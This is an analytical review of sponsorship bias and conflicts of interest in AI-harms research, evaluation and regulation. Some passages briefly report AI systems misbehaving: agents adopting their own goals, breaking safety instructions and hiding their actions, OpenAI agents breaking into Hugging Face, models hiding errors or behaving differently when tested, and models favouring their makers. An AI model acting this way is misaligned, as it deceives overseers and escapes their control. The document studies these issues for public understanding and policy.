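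Bak-Coleman judges the evaluators by a standard that METR set for itself. METR's policy requires staff to write down the full details of any conflict of interest among those working on a risk assessment, and then to ask whether a reasonable outsider who read those details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, with BP and Shell as the companies, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving", and evaluators called "Cleaner Futures", whom few people would call independent.

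Bak-Coleman expects evaluators' defenders to reply that some donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold theirs or changed their minds about the companies. He answers that he objects to the structure and to how the public will see it, whatever the individuals intend.

Bak-Coleman gives the replies too little weight. Someone who has sold their shares no longer gains when the company does well, and that gain is most of what makes a conflict financial. The oil comparison also leaves out the possibility that the donor behind "Carboniferous Giving" wants to limit drilling, which would change what one expected its evaluators to find. METR wrote its test for the staff on a particular assessment, but Bak-Coleman extends it to an organisation's donors. He also doesn't identify an evaluation that was too favourable to a developer.

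Still, the extension is reasonable if the question is whom the public will trust. A reader told only that an evaluator is "independent" would want to know if its director used to work for the company under evaluation, or if its main donor has money in AI. Evaluators with no such ties would be hard to find. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a study in which a quarter of the AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. Some of the people best able to test a model also learned how by building one. Evaluators could answer much of Bak-Coleman's objection by listing their donors and their staff's past employers in each report.

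### The UN panel

Governments have tried to avoid this problem by creating their own scientific body. The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. The panel reviews existing research and writes assessments for governments, so it depends on evidence that others produce.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report in July 2026. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel warned about developers assessing their own systems, but relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its claims about what AI can do. They also complain that the panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts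 or conditions, and that the report included no declarations of members' interests. They stress that this is not evidence of capture.

The UN requires members of its AI panel to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, according to the UN's *FAQ*, but this requirement does not itself make the disclosures public. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Governments could have settled how to handle the AI panel's disclosures when they created it. However, they could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel would set its rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

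In September, the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face breach. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The panel has at least one publicly documented link to the field's big donors, since its co-chair Bengio is also co-president of LawZero, which is funded by Tallinn, Coefficient Giving and others. The brief shows little sign that this link made the panel lenient towards developers. The panel's announcement, the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), identifies the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The panel is more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their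 own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

If Bengio's position at LawZero biases him, it more likely leads him to overstate the danger. LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a non-agentic alternative to the kind of system the brief warns about, so a finding that agents are dangerous helps the case for its work. That doesn't make the finding wrong, and Bengio was worried about AI agents before he founded LawZero. But readers should know about this interest, and a rule that applied only to ties with developers would not cover it.

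### Where "most" is true

Developers did not fund most of the AI research published at the leading conferences up to 2022, according to the papers' funding acknowledgments. They also don't appear to be the main source of grants for outside groups working on AI safety. Most of that money comes from a few philanthropists. Developers could be said to fund this work only indirectly, in that the philanthropists made their fortunes in, or invested in, companies that now build AI.

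Nobody seems to have counted the total spent on research into AI harms, including developers' own staff and computing power. Developers may well fund more than half of it, but that is a guess. There is even less data on research into harms such as discrimination, which the philanthropic figures barely cover.

The premise that developers dominate research on AI harms is much stronger for data and access than for funding. Developers hold the records of how people use their products, and before release they decide who can test a model. A regulator deciding whether a new model should go on sale may therefore have no evidence except first-party evaluation (a developer's testing of its own model), even if charities and governments paid for every conference paper on AI harms.

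## What has developers' weight done to what is studied and found?

AI developers publish fewer papers on AI safety than leading universities do, but other researchers cite the developers' papers far more often. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by six American universities and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Of these papers, 1,178 were on safety or reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

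### What companies and universities study

Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the universities they studied. They credited each institution by its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI employees among four authors counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Across all generative AI research, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another, which may explain part of this lead.

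The companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than the universities did (16% compared with 12%), but they concentrated on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends) and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did most of the influential work on bias. The count leaves out system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model, so it understates how much testing the companies report.

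Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks that appear once people are using a model.

But the universities' share was only 6%. Both figures are shares of all generative AI papers, not just safety papers, and come from a keyword search of titles and abstracts. A paper counted as medical if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, and only 26% of the medical papers were about safety or reliability.

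The table breaks the two figures down by subject, with the shares worked out from the number of papers.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| False or inaccurate answers | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
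| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

The companies wrote proportionately less than universities about medicine, misinformation and finance, and twice as much about false or inaccurate answers. They hardly differed on other topics. Universities have medical and business schools, which could explain the gaps in medicine and finance. Misinformation looks more like a subject that companies would rather avoid. Companies have a commercial reason to study inaccurate answers, because these make their products worse.

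Neither group published anything on addiction to chatbots or on users who form relationships with them, according to Strauss and colleagues. Company funding is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the universities neglected most of the same subjects. (It could be part of it, because the study sorted papers by where the authors worked and not by who paid them.)

Another cause is that outsiders lack access to the companies' usage records and have to rely on press reports of incidents and a few old collections of chats. A further cause is the time and money it takes to study people. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 70% of them academics, on what kept them from doing research with human subjects. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. One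 researcher abandoned a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000.

Academic habits also affect what is studied. Technical researchers in the survey valued human studies less than social scientists did, and some junior researchers said their supervisors discouraged such work. Even a university department with no company money might therefore produce mostly benchmarks.

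### What developers leave out of their own reports

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared what developers and outsiders report about the same kinds of harm. They collected 186 reports developers issued with new models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by third parties. They scored each for its detail on seven subjects: bias, offensive or violent content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the test and its result.

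First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Much of that gap comes from how the team found its sources. It included every developer's release report it could find, even if the report never mentioned bias. But it found third-party papers by searching for subjects such as bias, and a paper about bias will naturally score well on that subject.

Commercial interest doesn't explain the low scores very well either. Release reports by companies averaged 0.56, the same as those by non-profit developers and higher than those by governments (0.36). Reports by academic developers averaged only 0.77. The clearest exception was environmental impact, on which academics and non-profits reported more.

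Meta described its bias tests in detail for several early models but only vaguely for its most recent one, and Google and Anthropic showed similar declines. The average score for reporting environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The developers had evidently known how to report these costs, so difficulty can't be the reason they stopped. Scores for bias, however, rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter of the study.

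Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that build models. One said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything" about their environmental impact. The first added that companies often run evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by law. Interviewees said that companies test hard for offensive content because it could embarrass them. So a developer may study a present harm thoroughly when ignoring it would be bad for business.

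Developers have also been slow or unwilling to publish safety reports on some models. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes complaints about a late report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a thin one on Meta's Llama 4. OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's other models were more capable.

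None of this shows whether the results that developers do publish are too favourable. Reuel and colleagues scored reports on how much detail they gave, not on whether their findings were correct.

### The example of social media

Nobody seems to have traced the industry ties of researchers on AI harms as thoroughly as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did for social media researchers. They found that 49% of social media papers in leading journals had industry ties, usually undisclosed.

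The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more of these papers almost always had ties to a company. Papers with ties received about twice as much attention as the others, including more citations and more mentions in the news and in policy documents.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one paper in five had no industry tie among its authors, editors or reviewers. This estimate is less reliable than the 49%, because they assume that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who allowed journals to name them. A reviewer's recent paper with a Google employee is also a weak reason to doubt the study being reviewed.

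Ties were especially common in papers on how people share misinformation and scarce in papers on platform dynamics. There were nearly twice as many papers on misinformation sharing, but on average each received half as many citations. In the other three subjects, including mental health, ties were about as common as in the field overall. This is a little surprising if companies steer researchers away from harm, because mental health is one of the most damaging subjects for them.

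The study cannot show that companies caused these patterns. Companies may seek out researchers who are already prominent, or their support may help researchers become prominent. Papers with ties to companies may attract attention because they contain data that nobody else has. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the papers' subjects but not their conclusions, and they call for research on whether papers with ties reach different findings on the same subject.

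Researchers who study AI may depend less on companies than those who study social media, at least for some questions. Anyone can test a chatbot by asking it questions, whereas only Meta can change what millions of people see on Facebook. But a researcher who wants to know how a chatbot affects its users over several months needs either the developer's records or a lot of money.

### Research that developers held back

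Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the companies and universities published less research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

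Researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* notes that DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company that only wanted to look better than its rivals would have published the work on OpenAI. The reports describe the rules mainly as a way to protect Google's competitive position, which seems plausible. Whatever the motive, the public lost evidence about both companies' products.

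The accusations against OpenAI are more directly about harm. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the negative economic effects of AI, such as the jobs it might replace. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, had left that September and described in a farewell message a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other team member had left. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, as CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) reports.

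Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had made a milder complaint when he left in 2024. He said the publishing constraints had "become too much", but explained that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important because OpenAI was now so prominent and so many people reviewed its work from different angles. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the company's chief economist reports to its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, a former political adviser known for damage control.

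OpenAI's economists have since published a fairly reassuring study of jobs. According to Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, they put just 18% of American jobs at "relatively higher risk" of disappearing in the near term, and thought even those jobs were more likely to be reorganised or to expand than to be lost. The company's report, *The AI jobs transition framework*, warns against both overstating the immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact.

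One would expect this from an advocacy arm, but also from honest economists who found that the near-term danger was modest. Outsiders can't tell which from the published study. They would need to see what the team had wanted to publish and didn't. The team itself writes in *The “How” and “Why”* that it cannot be "the sole source of truth" on the economics of AI.

In 2026, Google similarly decided to move its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports concerns that this would reduce the team's independence and access. Both companies' structures put people who study harm under executives responsible for external relations, though neither structure proves that anyone has altered a finding.

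In late 2026, DeepMind employees objected to contracts that barred them for life from criticising the company. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google answered that it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new hires, but employees wanted it to change the old contracts too.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over their work with outside evaluators. The company said an internal investigation had found that they had broken its rules on sensitive information in a "significant breach of trust". The researchers said working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* reports that they also warned that their dismissal would make other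 safety staff afraid to raise concerns. A company can have good reasons to protect sensitive information, and outsiders don't know enough to judge who was right. Even if OpenAI was entirely right, the dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators.

Most of these accusations come from current or former employees, often anonymous, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to reporters. But hardly anyone else could know about a result that a company never published.

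### Alarming findings that developers publish

Developers often publish bad news about their own models, which is the best evidence that they do not simply suppress unfavourable findings. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six new incidents of worrying behaviour under a new system for reporting misalignment, meaning cases where a model does not act as its developer intends. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had hidden errors. According to *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026), the company also said it did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

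Other developers have done the same. Strauss and colleagues, who are generally critical of the companies, cite a 2025 report in which Anthropic described how people had used its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of political bots. They also credit Anthropic with research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

These disclosures deserve a good deal of trust, as a maker's findings against its own product generally do. They also make it implausible that developers suppress every unfavourable finding. A company preparing to sell more powerful models gains little from announcing that the industry cannot safely keep up its pace.

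However, developers choose which incidents to disclose, and candour about one kind of harm is weak evidence of candour about another. Strauss and colleagues complain that companies' risk disclosures are almost entirely about malicious use and omit profitable uses that may do as much harm. They point to lawsuits alleging that Character.ai designed addictive chatbots that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. A developer and its customers both want to fix a model that hides its errors, but fixing a chatbot that keeps lonely users talking for hours may cost the developer money. Sponsorship bias is therefore more likely in research on such chatbots, and we can learn little about that bias from OpenAI's disclosures about misalignment.

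### Distant dangers and present ones

Some critics think alarming findings serve the developers' interests. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies. American tobacco executives met in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead draw attention to the possibility that AI could one day wipe out civilisation, which makes its current harms seem small and supports the idea that only the companies can control what they have built.

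Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. Politicians had until then been discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the EU was negotiating its AI Act. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was talking about existential risk and praising voluntary rules the companies had designed. According to Kayser-Bril, she later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

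This sequence doesn't establish a strategy, because someone can sincerely want everybody to stop and still refuse to stop alone, which would only give a competitor the lead. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned any of it in a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely saw how well the message worked and continued.

The obvious reply is that the dangers are real. Since Kayser-Bril wrote in April 2026, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, so the fear that AI systems might escape their developers' control is no longer just about the distant future. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. If talk of catastrophe were only a way to distract politicians, employees would have little reason to tell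 reporters the same thing about unreleased models.

A sceptic could answer that people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to work at these companies. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities partly to a philosophy of existential risk that many of their researchers share. But people outside the companies share the concern too. Bo and colleagues asked mostly academic researchers to rate four scenarios by likelihood and severity, and they judged human extinction and biased decisions to be riskier than the other two. They also thought biased decisions were more imminent than extinction, so they did not dismiss one danger because they worried about the other.

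The distant dangers can be real even if emphasizing them is convenient for developers. O'Connor and Freeborn's model of distraction doesn't quite fit this case because it applies when two causes compete to explain the same harm, as sugary drinks and inactivity did for obesity. Evidence that an AI agent might escape control doesn't make it less likely that a chatbot harms teenagers. The two harms compete only for attention, money and time in parliament.

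That competition is a drawback, but it isn't clear that developers benefit from it. Rules against catastrophe could be far more expensive for them than rules against bias, particularly if governments limited how fast companies can build more powerful models. The more worrying possibility is that developers will get public credit for studying the harms they talk about, and that nobody will have the data to study the rest.

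### How to test for sponsorship bias

All this evidence is about what researchers study, how much they report and what companies let them publish. Nobody appears to have tested whether developers' studies of AI harms reach more favourable conclusions than independent studies of the same question.

Such a test would start with a question that many researchers have asked, such as how often a given model gives dangerous medical advice. Someone would collect every study of it, including unpublished ones where possible, and find out who paid for each. Free computing power, access to models and shares in an AI company would have to count as funding. Other people, who did not know the funder, would judge whether each study's results and conclusions were reassuring, a method Lesser and colleagues used for research on drinks.

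A better design, modelled on Oostrom's comparison of rival antidepressants, would compare developers' tests of one another's models. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic could each measure how often both companies' models deceive users. If each company found that its own model deceived users less often, at least one company's results would be misleading. If the same thing happened across many pairs, bias would be the likely explanation. Some of the material already exists, since Reuel and colleagues found 20 sources in which developers reported results for both their own and other companies' models.

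Researchers would probably want AI models to help them sort the papers, but the models may favor their makers. Strauss and colleagues used an OpenAI model to classify papers, including OpenAI's own. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a preregistered test of whether models play down controversies about their makers, found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favored their own companies. It found no evidence of this for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. However, the models showed no bias when they graded other models' answers, which is closer to the work of sorting papers.

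The number of studies may be a bigger obstacle. If sponsorship raised the share of reassuring results from 50% to 64%, as in Cochrane's drug trials, a comparison would need about 190 sponsored studies and 190 unsponsored ones for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A gap like the one in the mobile phone experiments, 18% against 67%, would take only about 12 of each. AI researchers could therefore find a very large bias fairly soon, but would have trouble detecting a moderate one before developers replaced the models studied.

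## Should the law wait for proof that AI causes harm?

It could take years to find out how much developers' funding has biased research on AI harms, but governments are already deciding what to regulate. Some scholars and politicians want strong evidence of harm before governments impose costly rules. Others reply that the evidence is weak partly because no rule requires anyone to produce it. The two sides argued in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm.

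### The case for strong evidence first

On 24 September 2024, seventeen academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). This is the article in which five authors had undisclosed company affiliations. The academics wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They feared that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. Five days after the article appeared, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

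Neither document calls for waiting until people have been hurt. Newsom wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected more specifically that the bill selected models by cost and size, so it would have applied strict standards to basic uses of a large model and might have missed a small model that was more dangerous. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied in a California State Senate press release that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The seventeen academics wanted early-warning systems and more transparency, though they thought many details needed further study.

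Several of them then helped to write a report that Newsom had requested, and went further. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended that the state protect whistleblowers and outside testers, collect reports of harm, and require developers to publish information about their systems. They also wrote that policy can rest on prediction as well as on observed harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be destructive. They changed their emphasis more than they reversed their view, because the report took no position on any particular bill. The nuclear comparison is also somewhat weak, because physicists could predict the explosion from a theory they had already tested, and nobody has a comparable theory of what an AI model will do.

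Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, make the more basic objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that nobody can give a well-founded probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. There is no record of similar events or precise model for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The downsides of restricting AI are also very uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

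The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that a rule needs more justification if it acts on predicted harm, burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The paper notes that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking possible. The paper also expects rivals to match any restricted AI model within months, so it favours spending money on defences instead, such as better security for hospitals and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

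The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will probably begin to improve itself within two to ten years, after which assumptions about what it can't do will no longer hold. No rule about burdens of proof can settle this disagreement about the future of the technology.

But uncertainty about the probability of harm does not settle whether a government should allow a product. A government that allows one is acting as if the probability were below the threshold *B*/(*B* + *H*), even if no one has estimated it. The appeal to freedom is a better reason for putting the burden on those who want restrictions. It works well for a product that endangers only its users, but less well for one that endangers people who never agreed to the risk and could reasonably reject the belief that it is small.

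### The case against waiting

If lawmakers wait until they have observed a catastrophe, their rule comes too late to prevent it, as the newsletter Transformer pointed out soon after the veto. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell add that the existing evidence is skewed. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A model's insults to an ethnic group are much easier to notice than its tendency to associate the group with slightly worse traits. A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches made engineers more willing to neglect warnings before the launch that destroyed it in 1986.

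Casper and colleagues are less fair to their opponents. They quote Newsom's line about empirical evidence but not the one about catastrophe. They also invite readers to guess which of three calls for more evidence came from critics of AI regulation and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The quotations sound alike, but someone who honestly thought the evidence was weak would use much the same words.

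Casper and colleagues' main contribution is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals, including registering models with the government, reporting on risk assessments, monitoring models after release and reporting serious incidents.

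Developers might object that these measures are burdensome. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to take some of the most demanding ones. This reply is weaker for small developers, since registering a model is only paperwork but an independent risk assessment could be expensive. Developers might also object that the measures will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply, very convincingly, that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy has no reason to protect itself from information.

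The two camps now hardly disagree about process rules. Narayanan and Kapoor also support "evidence-seeking policies", including transparency requirements and legal protection for researchers. The dispute is mainly about bills such as SB 1047, which are only partly process rules. According to Transformer, the bill would have forced companies to write safety commitments and keep to them, but would not have specified their content. It could therefore have blocked the release of a model if the company's own plan required withholding it.

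Transformer's preferred compromise was the "if-then commitment", under which a developer must have certain protections in place once its model reaches a specified capability. For example, if a model can stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons, the developer must prevent even determined users from getting such advice from it. No restriction takes effect until someone finds the dangerous capability.

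Kehoe's promise of 1925 was also an if-then commitment, but it didn't define the hazard, require anyone to look for it, or let anyone enforce the promise. An if-then commitment for AI is an improvement only if it does all three, and the companies' voluntary commitments leave enforcement to the companies themselves.

### Why the burden might belong with the developer

A developer can usually produce evidence about its model more easily than anyone else because it has the model, the records of how people use it and the staff who trained it. A regulator that has to prove a violation without these is at a disadvantage. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) notes that this disadvantage has led policy researchers to propose moving the burden of proof to developers.

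Singh and colleagues then worked out when such a rule can succeed. In their model, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and earns it back only if its system does well on the regulator's tests, so a developer that expects to fail stays out. They proved that the regulator can keep out every bad system and admit every good one only if every random mixture of failing systems also fails and a technical condition is met.

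Many reasonable rules do not meet this condition. Suppose a system must score above 70% on each of two tasks. Model A scores 90% and 60%, and model B scores 60% and 90%, so both fail. A developer could send each user's question to A or B at random and score 75% on both tasks. The regulator would see the same results from a developer whose single model scores 75% on both, so it must admit both developers or exclude both. Any checklist with several separate requirements is likely to have this weakness.

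Another argument is that the law hardly needs to intervene, because people already hold silence against whoever has the evidence. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that buyers will assume any information a seller withholds is unfavourable, and Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) reached a similar result. If ten sellers have products with qualities from 1 to 10, one each, and all of them stay silent, buyers assume the average, 5.5. The seller with a 10 gains by revealing it. The average of the others is then 5, so the seller with a 9 reveals it too, and so on until only the worst seller has nothing to gain.

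This "unravelling" requires that sellers can't lie and that disclosure costs them nothing, as *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains. It also requires buyers to be suspicious when sellers disclose nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin tested the theory in a laboratory game, described in Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*. Players with private information revealed it when it was favourable and otherwise withheld it, and the other players were not suspicious enough when they did. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes that AI developers can be similarly selective about the benchmark results they publish.

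A bigger problem for AI is that outsiders often don't know whether a silent developer has tested its product, and the rarer testing is, the less they can infer from silence. Suppose 100 developers each have one product, half the products are harmful, and half the developers test theirs. The 25 who find their product safe announce it. Of the 75 who stay silent, 50 have a harmful product, so a silent developer's product has a 67% chance of being harmful. If only ten developers test, 95 stay silent and the chance is 53%, barely more than the 50% outsiders would have assumed without any announcements.

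Developers may also keep quiet about a danger because a warning could speed up their competitors. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability and can warn the public. The warning helps people defend themselves, but it also reveals to competitors how far the laboratory's research has advanced, and they may speed up in response. In the model, the most advanced laboratories therefore withhold warnings more often. Ding finds that a confidential channel to a narrower audience can reduce this problem.

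The best argument for reversing the burden of proof is that companies can otherwise gain by not looking for harm. Wagner (2004) argued in *Commons Ignorance* that American environmental law did not require companies to assess the harm they might be doing, and penalised them with more regulation if they did. An article on the UC Davis School of Law faculty blog calls the failure to test chemicals "a rational response" to markets, liability rules and regulation. It proposes that failing to test should itself be grounds for a lawsuit, even if nobody can show an injury. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw could help the other side in court.

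A law that only requires developers to publish what they know could give them even less reason to test, because a developer that never runs a test has nothing to publish. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, includes a suggestion to shield companies from some liability when they disclose risks. A reversed burden of proof instead requires developers to show that a product is safe. An untested product fails that requirement, so developers no longer benefit from not knowing its risks.

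Wagner's theory fits dangerous capabilities poorly, because developers test for them extensively and publish alarming results, which a company that preferred ignorance would not do. It better fits the environmental costs that developers have stopped reporting, and perhaps the effects of chatbots on lonely users.

### When the developer does not know either

These arguments all depend on the developer knowing, or being able to find out, whether its product is harmful. This includes Singh and colleagues' result, because a developer that wrongly believes its system is good will pay the fee and enter the market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Developers face much the same dilemma.

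How much a developer can prove depends on the harm. *Position* (2026), a paper on what tests can establish, finds that observing a model's behaviour is often enough to assess demographic bias or the limits of a narrow capability, but argues that governments are also starting to demand proof of properties that current methods can't verify. One reason to worry about such methods, according to the California report, is that models can often detect when someone is testing them and might behave differently after release.

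A developer could probably meet a burden of proof on bias, but perhaps nobody can yet prove that a very capable model would never try to escape control. If nobody can, requiring proof amounts to a ban. A ban could still be right if the possible loss is large enough, but its supporters should defend it on those grounds, not as a way to get information that the developer doesn't have. The developer is still better able than anyone else to find out, because it can pay for the research, release the model to fewer people first and record what happens.

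The law could also require companies to prove something simpler. Ravi Iyer, a technology psychologist who used to work at Meta, told British MPs in June 2026 that social media platforms should count as unsafe for children until they show that they lack certain features, according to Computer Weekly's *Platforms must shoulder burden of proof for social media design*. A company can easily prove that it sends no notifications at night, but it is impossible to prove that its product harms no child. Someone must first decide which features to list, though, and the public still bears the burden of proving that those features are harmful.

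### A threshold that falls when companies obstruct research

Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias proposed a middle position in *Science* in 2025. According to a summary by the University of Cambridge, where Orben works, they describe a "negative feedback cycle" in which technology companies leave safety research to independent scientists, who lack data and money. The scientists can't produce good causal evidence in time, so governments struggle to regulate, and the companies have even less reason to fund the research.

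Orben and Matias propose testing remedies while scientists are still gathering evidence of harm. Panels of experts or members of the public would set the "minimum viable evidence" needed to start a test. Less evidence would be needed if a company obstructed or failed to support independent research and was not open about its own safety testing.

Suppose a panel would normally order a trial limit on teenagers' late-night chatbot use if it thought the chance of harm was at least 20%, but would lower that threshold to 10% for a developer that refused to share its data. If the panel puts the chance at 15%, only a developer that has refused faces the trial. The lower threshold makes sharing worthwhile for any developer that expects its data to be reassuring.

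Strictly speaking, obstruction should not change the threshold. *B*/(*B* + *H*) depends on how much people lose from each kind of error, and a refusal to share data affects neither loss. At most, the refusal is a reason to think harm more likely. Lowering the threshold in response is a penalty meant to deter companies from obstructing research. That seems acceptable for a trial, which imposes only a small loss, is easy to reverse, and may itself show whether the harm exists. It would be much harder to defend for a permanent ban.

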